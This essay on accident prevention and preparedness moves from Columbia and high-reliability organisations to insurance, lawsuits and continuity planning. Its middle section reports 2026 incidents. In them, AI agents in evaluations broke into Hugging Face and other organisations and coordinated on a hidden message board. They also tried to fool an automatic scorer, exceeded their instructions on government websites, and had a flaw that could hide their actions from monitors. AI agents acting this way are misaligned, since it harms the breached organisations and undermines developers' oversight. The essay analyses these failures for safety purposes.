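On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't tell how bad the damage was. They tried three times to get images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers didn't pursue these requests, partly because nobody had shown a formal requirement for the images. The engineers couldn't easily show one without knowing whether the wing had a hole. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven people on board died.

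The accident investigators concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much as the foam. They also asked whether the crew could have been saved, and NASA's engineers judged that sending another shuttle would have been difficult and risky but possible. A better response might therefore have helped even after the foam struck.

Some organisations notice near misses better than others, and NASA's own performance varied over time. BYU News reports that Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found that NASA recorded and used more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. Columbia launched during a period of low reporting.

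NASA's estimates of the risk moved toward the engineers' figure over time. A study it commissioned in 1995 put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 145 per flight. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned to reassess its whole history, and estimated the risk at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. At 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be about 8%, so either the early crews were lucky or the later estimate was too high.

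When the shuttle programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

### Whether organisations can prevent accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are **interactively complex**, which means that failures in different parts can combine in ways that nobody expected and operators can't quickly understand. They are also **tightly coupled**, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island, where minor faults and misunderstandings combined within minutes.

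Extra safeguards don't always make such a system safer, because they also make it more complex. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

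A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and American aircraft carriers, which were complex and dangerous but had very few serious accidents. They called them **high-reliability organisations**. Later researchers found that people in such organisations worry about small failures and leave urgent decisions to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. When a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, officers diverted the planes in the air to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day they commended him at a ceremony.

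Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, including the incident with the bear. He had expected the record to support high reliability theory, but he found many close calls and evidence that the military had covered up or misread some of them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better.

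Perrow's theory is hard to test fairly because he gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling, and because a system with no accident may just not have had one yet. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so its research can't show that others would get similar results by copying them. The two views also concern somewhat different accidents. Perrow didn't count Challenger as a normal accident, because engineers already knew about the weakness in the O-rings. The high-reliability research seems most useful for dangers like this that somebody has noticed, and Perrow's theory for dangers that nobody could have understood in time.

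### The AI agent incidents of 2026

Both kinds of danger were present when AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026. Most of the known cases began in tests or training, where developers had removed some of the safeguards the public versions have.

| Incident | When it began | How the developer noticed | When it became public | What the developer paused or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
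| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Warning signs from May, break-in on 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link confirmed the next day | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Stopped the evaluation on 19–20 July and the main model on 25 July |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during evaluations | From April | Search of past transcripts | 30 July | Halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks |
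| OpenAI agents exceed their instructions on US government websites | Summer | Review of past incidents | 25 September | Warned the agencies |
| OpenAI research model gets limited internet access | 20 September | Not reported in detail | By late September | Paused training of the most capable models until 1 October |

Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's breaches involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The company had misconfigured the evaluations. It disclosed the fourth breach in September. Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

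*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found keys to Department of Education data but took only public information. Without being asked, they also posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

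### Where OpenAI lost its warnings

Readers of OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach can follow the warnings from one group of employees to another. From May, the company's agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal service built for another purpose.

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
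- **27 June.** A monitoring tool alerted the security staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
- **5 July.** The service had crashed under the agents' activity. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and repaired some of its weaknesses. But the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board, and cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July.
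- **17 July.** A day after Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked, OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.
- **19 July.** Another alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, and the next day it found evidence that its agents were behind the attack.

The staff who investigated on 27 June recognised that something unusual was happening. They had found agents communicating and moving through the network without permission, but judged that the test could continue, so the first clear failure was in prioritisation. OpenAI took another 22 days to stop the test. In early July the company mobilised quickly to repair the service, but treated the episode more as a software fault than as a warning about its agents. This was a failure of recognition higher up in the company, and it resembles the way Thiokol's objection failed to reach the officials who approved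 the launch.

Stopping the evaluation in June might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI could have repaired the service and restarted, as it did in July. OpenAI accepts that some signals could have led to an earlier response. It also claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the June alert reached the right people, and they let the test continue.

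Perrow's theory fits the agents' side of the incident better. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages. After one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours. OpenAI had tested agents one at a time in supposedly separate environments, so few people would have predicted what they would do together. OpenAI says it is working on isolating them properly, which would make the system less tightly coupled.

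Even the cause took time to establish. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding the test's answers online. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Hiding the answers better, without other changes, would therefore leave the agents with the same reason to attack.

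OpenAI's investigation also found a mistake in training that resembles the one in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment. Axios reports that some models received rewards after using methods their developers never intended, including one agent that copied an answer from a program it was supposed to recreate. The training system graded the result without checking how the agent got it, which can make such behaviour more common.

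### Whether developers have learned

OpenAI responded faster in September than it had in the summer. The research model gained internet access on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October, so OpenAI seems to have paused on the same day the model gained access. Condon's report dates the decision to pause five days later, just after the disclosure about government websites, so the company may have begun the pause before announcing it.

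OpenAI also used the pause to test its defences. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found new flaws, which it then fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so OpenAI told its maintainers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. For the review of the July incident, it gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. An organisation that only wanted people to forget a near miss would share far less.

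Some of the planned changes resemble what high-reliability organisations do. OpenAI is working on a system that will end an evaluation automatically if the staff on call don't answer an alert quickly. It is also deciding in advance which kinds of behaviour employees must report to their superiors and who can order a pause. Such rules would have given the staff on duty on 27 June less freedom to let the test continue. They will work only if people keep following them even after repeated false alarms have interrupted important training runs.

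OpenAI's report describes the July incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events, but also as a critical shift in what attackers can do. Going by Tinsley and colleagues' results, employees who remember the first description will probably become less careful than those who remember the second.

The evidence that OpenAI has fixed the underlying problem is weaker. A model got onto the internet again about two months after the Hugging Face breach, despite the changes the company had made. On 22 October, METR and Redwood said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

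NASA stopped flying for about two and a half years after each shuttle accident. A pause that OpenAI announced in August delayed some training by two weeks and its largest planned run until 28 August, and its September pause lasted 11 days. The comparison is harsh on OpenAI, since nobody died at Hugging Face and engineers can change software much faster than a rocket. But NASA also had no competitor ready to overtake it while it was grounded. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September, eight days after it published its report on the breach.

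A pause may be short because the repairs were quick rather than because of competition, so the developers' own words are better evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone partly because its rivals might not stop, and the heads of both companies have called for the industry to slow down. They would have less need for others to join them if stopping alone did them little harm. But developers might exaggerate the pressure, since it gives them an excuse for what they already want to do. Either way, the American government gave them little help. Condon reports that in September President Trump said the country was ahead of China and so was not going to be "putting on brakes".

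OpenAI paused despite real drawbacks, so competition didn't prevent it from responding. Competition probably influenced how long the company stopped and how much it kept running, though nobody outside can say by how much. OpenAI had said it would resume when it was confident of having additional safeguards, and it decided for itself when it had met that condition. In December 2026 American developers still make this decision themselves, since the White House accord is voluntary and Illinois won't require audits until 2028.

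## Preparing when the probability is unknown

Suppose an accident that would cost a company £500 million has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. A safety measure costing £1 million a year would halve that chance. It would cut the expected annual loss from £2.5 million to £1.25 million, saving more than it costs, so the company should buy it. But if the true chance of an accident is ten times lower, the expected saving is only £125,000 a year, an eighth of the measure's cost.

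The company may never find out which figure is right, but it can sometimes decide anyway. The measure pays for itself if the yearly chance is above 1 in 250, so the company should buy it even if experts disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 20 or 1 in 100. The decision is harder when plausible estimates fall on both sides of 1 in 250.

### Choosing a plan that works across the range

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed **robust decision making** for problems under deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on a model. Analysts look for a plan that does acceptably well across the whole range of plausible futures, rather than the best plan for the most likely one.

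Suppose the company thinks the yearly chance is somewhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50. It could also buy a cheaper measure that costs £250,000 a year and reduces the chance by 40%. The table gives the total yearly cost of each choice, including the expected loss.

| True yearly chance | No measure | Cheaper measure | Full measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | £10 million | £6.25 million | £6 million |
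| 1 in 200 | £2.5 million | £1.75 million | £2.25 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | £0.25 million | £0.4 million | £1.125 million |

The cheaper measure is the best choice only in the middle row, but in the other two rows it costs at most £250,000 a year more than the best choice. Buying nothing could cost £4 million a year more than the best choice, and buying the full measure could cost £875,000 more. The company can also start with the cheaper measure and add the rest if, say, a similar firm has an accident.

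In larger studies, a computer tests a plan against hundreds of combinations of assumptions. Analysts look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. A water agency east of Los Angeles tried this in the 2000s and found that its long-term plan became too expensive in more than half of 200 simulated futures. This result gave the agency a reason to save more water early and decide later whether it needed new supplies. Nobody can yet say whether such plans turn out better than ordinary ones, because most cover decades.

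The answer also depends on which futures the analysts consider plausible. If the company extended its range to include a 1 in 5 chance, the cheaper measure could be more than £9 million a year worse than the full one. People may disagree about the range for an AI catastrophe as much as they do about the probability.

### The precautionary principle

Governments often appeal to the **precautionary principle** when they act on a danger before the evidence is complete. In the version that countries adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The company's calculation is consistent with this modest claim.

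Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require anyone who wants to do something risky to show first that it is safe. A resident of Hawaii applied this idea to AI when he asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate its safety measures. According to his account in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president.

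The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because inaction has risks too. Germany decided to close its nuclear plants after Fukushima, and burned more coal as a result. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Slowing down AI could similarly delay new medicines.

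The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and face an outcome they could not accept. Extinction clearly meets the third condition, but someone with an illness that AI might help cure has good reason to deny that the second is met.

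The strong precautionary principle seems more useful for deciding who has to provide evidence than for deciding what to do. In Britain, offshore operators must show that a platform is safe before they run it, and this requirement has not stopped oil production.

### Reserves, backups and exercises

Some preparations help against many kinds of disaster, so an organisation can choose them without knowing which disaster is most likely. The simplest is to hold more money, stock or equipment than the organisation normally needs. Òscar Jordà and colleagues studied banking in 17 countries since 1870 and found that countries whose banks had more capital were no less likely to have a financial crisis, but recovered faster when they had one.

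A backup is useful only if it survives whatever disables the original. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, a New York hospital had to evacuate about 300 patients when its emergency power failed. Floodwater had reached basement equipment that supplied fuel to the generators.

A **continuity plan** sets out how an organisation will keep its essential work going. It lists the activities that can't stop for long, how long each could stop, what each depends on, and how staff would manage without those things. The shipping company Maersk had to improvise much of this in June 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread through its network. Maersk had about 150 copies of the database that controlled access to its computers, but the copies were linked and the malware wiped almost all of them. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Staff kept most of the cargo moving by hand during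 the ten days it took to rebuild the company's systems. The attack cost Maersk up to $300 million.

Organisations hold exercises to find such weaknesses earlier. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, Morgan Stanley's head of security there, Rick Rescorla, made staff practise evacuating. On 11 September 2001, nearly all of the firm's roughly 2,700 employees in the south tower got out. The drills probably saved lives, although it also helped that the firm's offices were below the floors the plane hit. Systematic evidence for exercises is weaker. Studies of health emergency exercises usually find that participants feel better prepared afterwards, but few measure how they perform in a real emergency. An exercise also achieves little if nobody acts on its results, as the UK found with its pandemic planning.

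### Recovery and resolution plans for banks

Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have required large banks to plan for their own failure. In a **recovery plan**, the bank chooses warning signs, such as falling capital, and lists what it could do to save itself if they appeared, such as selling a business or raising money from shareholders. A **resolution plan**, or "living will", covers what happens if the bank can't recover. It identifies the services that customers can't do without, such as payments, and shows which company in the group provides each one. It also explains how the authorities could sell the bank, close it or make its creditors absorb the losses while keeping those services running.

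Several bank failures in March 2023 tested these plans. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first resolution plan only three months earlier. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next, so regulators closed the bank that Friday morning with no buyer ready. By Sunday the US government had promised to protect all the bank's depositors, including those with deposits above the insured limit. The bank could have borrowed from the Federal Reserve against its bonds, but it hadn't tested the arrangement in 2022 and couldn't transfer enough bonds as collateral in time.

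Credit Suisse was much larger, and its resolution plan had taken years to prepare, but the Swiss authorities instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS with state guarantees. They did so partly because they feared that using the plan would cause panic in the markets. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, later concluded that the plan would have been a workable alternative. That may be true, but no country has yet used such a plan on a bank of that size.

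Resolution plans have worked better for smaller banks. The Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and customers kept access to their money. Legal powers and a willing buyer seem to have mattered more than the details of any written plan.

### Why a firm underprepares for harm to others

Banks have to plan for failure partly because their owners would bear only some of the cost. **Limited liability** means shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but its creditors and victims can't take the shareholders' other property.

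Suppose a firm worth £10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing £100 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is £100 million a year, but the owners can't lose more than £10 billion, so their expected loss is £10 million a year. A safety measure that halved the chance would be worth £50 million a year to society and £5 million a year to the owners. If it cost £20 million a year, the owners would have a financial reason to refuse it, even if courts would make the firm pay everything it has.

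Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after Steven Shavell's 1986 analysis of people who can't pay what a court orders. Managers may still buy the measure because they care about the victims or their own reputations, or because they fear prison. But firms can make the problem worse by moving dangerous work into small subsidiaries. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had become more common in hazardous American industries as courts made it easier to sue.

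The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging AI developers for disasters that they narrowly avoid. If an accident did £1 million of harm but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing £100 billion, a court would add £100 million in punitive damages. A firm worth £10 billion could pay that, but not £100 billion. But the court would need a credible source for the 1 in 1,000 probability, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm.

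### The loss-of-control lawsuits

A court can also issue an injunction, which orders a company to stop or change what it is doing. An injunction doesn't depend on how much the company could pay after a disaster. Both of the main lawsuits over loss of control that reached California's courts in November 2026 ask for one.

Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, OpenAI and three other developers to stop them developing or deploying new models. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. They also list incidents, such as an AI model sending a false report to the police in Philadelphia.

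Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups claim the companies have endangered public health and interfered with the use of property such as computer systems. The groups also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The diverted resources matter because California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and the state's supreme court accepted diverted resources as such a loss in 2023. The groups still have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry largely because of harm that hasn't happened yet.

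California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is narrower, targeting only OpenAI and focusing on the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. His office claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's account partly supports that claim, since its staff had seen agents using a hidden message board weeks earlier.

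California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models, but that doesn't show OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

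The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is too little to affect OpenAI much. An injunction or an order to give up profits would affect it more. No court had ruled on the allegations by mid-November.

Other suits overlap with these. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes October lawsuits in which eight state attorneys general make a different complaint, that ChatGPT's design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

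### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurance could reduce a firm's reluctance to prepare, because an insurer has its own money at stake and can charge careless customers more. American fire insurers founded the association that still writes many of the country's fire safety codes. However, many insurers are securing the right not to cover AI risks.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research organisation CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to exclude AI from standard business policies. State regulators have approved over 80% of these requests. One insurer's wording would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an unproven accusation. Some insurers may never use these exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

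AI risks are difficult to insure because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing £1 million. It expects to pay £10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than £20 million in a year is less than 1 in 500. If the losses would all come from the failure of one model that every company uses, the expected payment is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying £1 billion. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI could cause losses to build up across different kinds of policy.

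Insurers also can't easily see how a customer uses AI, and they have little data on what failures cost. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but CSIS puts the usual maximum at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million in October 2025. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the company has promised others unlimited compensation for certain losses. Developers can also limit their losses by contract. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as copyright claims, so much of the risk stays with the customer.

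Some experts expect these problems to fade as the market matures, as happened with cyber insurance. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worries are exaggerated, and point out that existing policies pay some AI claims. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the industry could achieve cover worth billions by 2030 if it coordinates, but deals with loss of control and other catastrophes separately.

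More insurance wouldn't necessarily reduce harm. In a blog post for LawAI, an employee of an AI insurer asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely use legal manoeuvres to protect their customers from claims. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent, because it took about 20 years to mature and insurers still have no reliable way to check their customers' security.

### Government backstops

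Governments have helped to insure risks that private insurers would not take on alone. The United States has had a layered scheme for nuclear power since 1957. Each operator buys up to $500 million of private insurance for a site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, now worth more than $15 billion. If that is not enough, Congress has promised to decide what else to do. The private insurance paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, but no accident has yet drawn on the shared fund.

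CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI and introduce it in stages. It cites a rough proposal by an industry coalition in which a developer would be responsible for about the first $500 million of damage and the industry would provide a fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. The fund would cover only part of a £100 billion disaster, but it would give each developer a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety, as nuclear operators already have. Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS research, developed another of CSIS's recommendations, which is to license private bodies to verify AI systems.

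A government scheme can also encourage carelessness, since taxpayers bear the largest losses. The same coalition warns that the American terrorism scheme is in practice a subsidy. Investors could take some of the risk instead by buying catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that these pay high interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The contract would have to define an AI disaster precisely enough for both sides to agree that one had occurred.

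### Putting a price on imaginary disasters

An exercise from the terrorism scheme may be easier to copy than the scheme itself. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two co-authors proposed an AI version in August 2026. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, describe how it works:

1. The US Treasury writes a detailed scenario each year. In the 2026 one, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware shuts down a large cloud provider for up to a week.
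2. Insurers estimate what they would have to pay for property damage, lost business, disability claims and so on. All but the smallest must take part, and at least 90% respond.
3. They work out how much would fall on each insurer, on the rest of the industry and on the government.
4. An outside organisation combines the answers and removes the insurers' names before the Treasury sees them.

The estimated cost of one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, was more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. War games about AI already exist, but Carpenter and colleagues say nobody regularly asks insurers to estimate what the imagined disasters would cost.

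Some supporters of having insurers price AI risk accept that an AI catastrophe might be worldwide or trigger other catastrophes, which would make it much harder to price than a plane crash. But they argue that the damage might still be of a familiar kind, since insurers can estimate the cost of a long power cut whether or not AI caused it. They also expect pricing to calm exaggerated fears, because insurers would have to quantify vague scenarios.

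The exercise would estimate the size of a loss but not its probability. In the example of the £500 million accident, it would supply the £500 million but not the 1 in 200. Knowing the size of a loss still lets an organisation work out how likely it must be for a precaution to be worthwhile. Against a $240 billion disaster, a measure that costs $10 million a year and halves the annual chance pays for itself if that chance is above 1 in 12,000. Insured losses leave out much of the harm, including most of the value of the lives lost, so the true threshold would be lower. The AI version of the exercise is so far only a proposal.

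### Planning for an AI emergency

Laws on reporting incidents are further along. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. An Illinois law signed in July sets a 72-hour deadline. These deadlines can't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack within about a day of confirming it, but that was more than a week after the attack began.

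A voluntary system might reveal more near misses. NASA has run a confidential database for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because reporting a mistake gives them some protection from punishment. CSIS wants a similar database for AI, which nobody has built yet, and argues that AI incidents are less sensitive than security flaws. This is true of a chatbot that invents a medical code, but not of an agent that finds a way out of its test environment, because a detailed report could help others do the same.

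Governments have practised parts of their response to AI incidents. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024, and published guidance on sharing information in January 2025. RAND has run war games about loss of control over AI, and concluded that governments have no common framework for responding to it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called leading banks together to discuss the threat. Carpenter and colleagues take this as an admission that nobody was ready, which may be harsh, since meeting before an attack is a form of preparation. In the UK, the AI minister has promised to prepare for serious incidents, but there is still no timetable.

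Developers have had more practice, because their models have already broken into other organisations' systems. Developers can stop a test, cut off its internet connection and withdraw the passwords an agent is using. OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted work after incidents, and OpenAI has used teams of agents to test its defences. None of this shows whether a developer could stop a model that was trying to avoid being stopped, or one that had copied itself to computers the developer doesn't control.

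Most companies don't train frontier models, but they increasingly depend on them. A model can become unavailable because of a technical fault, a safety problem or a government decision. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software caused an outage from which companies recovered at very different speeds. Most airlines were back to normal within a couple of days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews couldn't catch up.

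A company can prepare by arranging a second supplier, checking that the two don't rely on the same model or cloud provider, and keeping a way to do essential work by hand. Since January 2025, the European Union has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave critical technology suppliers and to test their continuity plans. For AI, the fallback also depends on people who can still do the work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced. After the doctors had become used to AI help, they found such growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study wasn't a controlled trial, so something else may explain part of the fall. A company can check for the same problem by switching its AI system off for a day and seeing what its staff can still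 do.

### When nobody could recover

The company at the start of this section could spend its £1 million on recovery measures that halve the loss from an accident, instead of on prevention that halves the chance of one. For a £500 million accident, either option saves £1.25 million a year on average, but the recovery measures are worth nothing if the accident would kill everyone.

Most preparations for ordinary disasters work only if people survive and can still act. A continuity plan needs staff, a lawsuit needs a plaintiff, and an insurance payout needs a recipient. People might survive a permanent loss of control over AI, but they could no longer count on being able to carry out their plans. Emergency measures still help against existential risk if they stop a smaller catastrophe from growing into an existential one. After a nuclear war, for example, producing food with little sunlight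 could prevent a famine from destroying what was left of civilisation.

Only prevention and early interruption help against the disaster itself, and interruption has to work the first time. OpenAI's 22-day delay in stopping its cybersecurity evaluation did limited damage because the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. A developer can shorten such delays by deciding in advance who may shut a model down and by practising the shutdown. It also has to keep the ability to withdraw the model, which it has while the model runs only on its own computers but loses if it publishes the weights, because it can't get them back.
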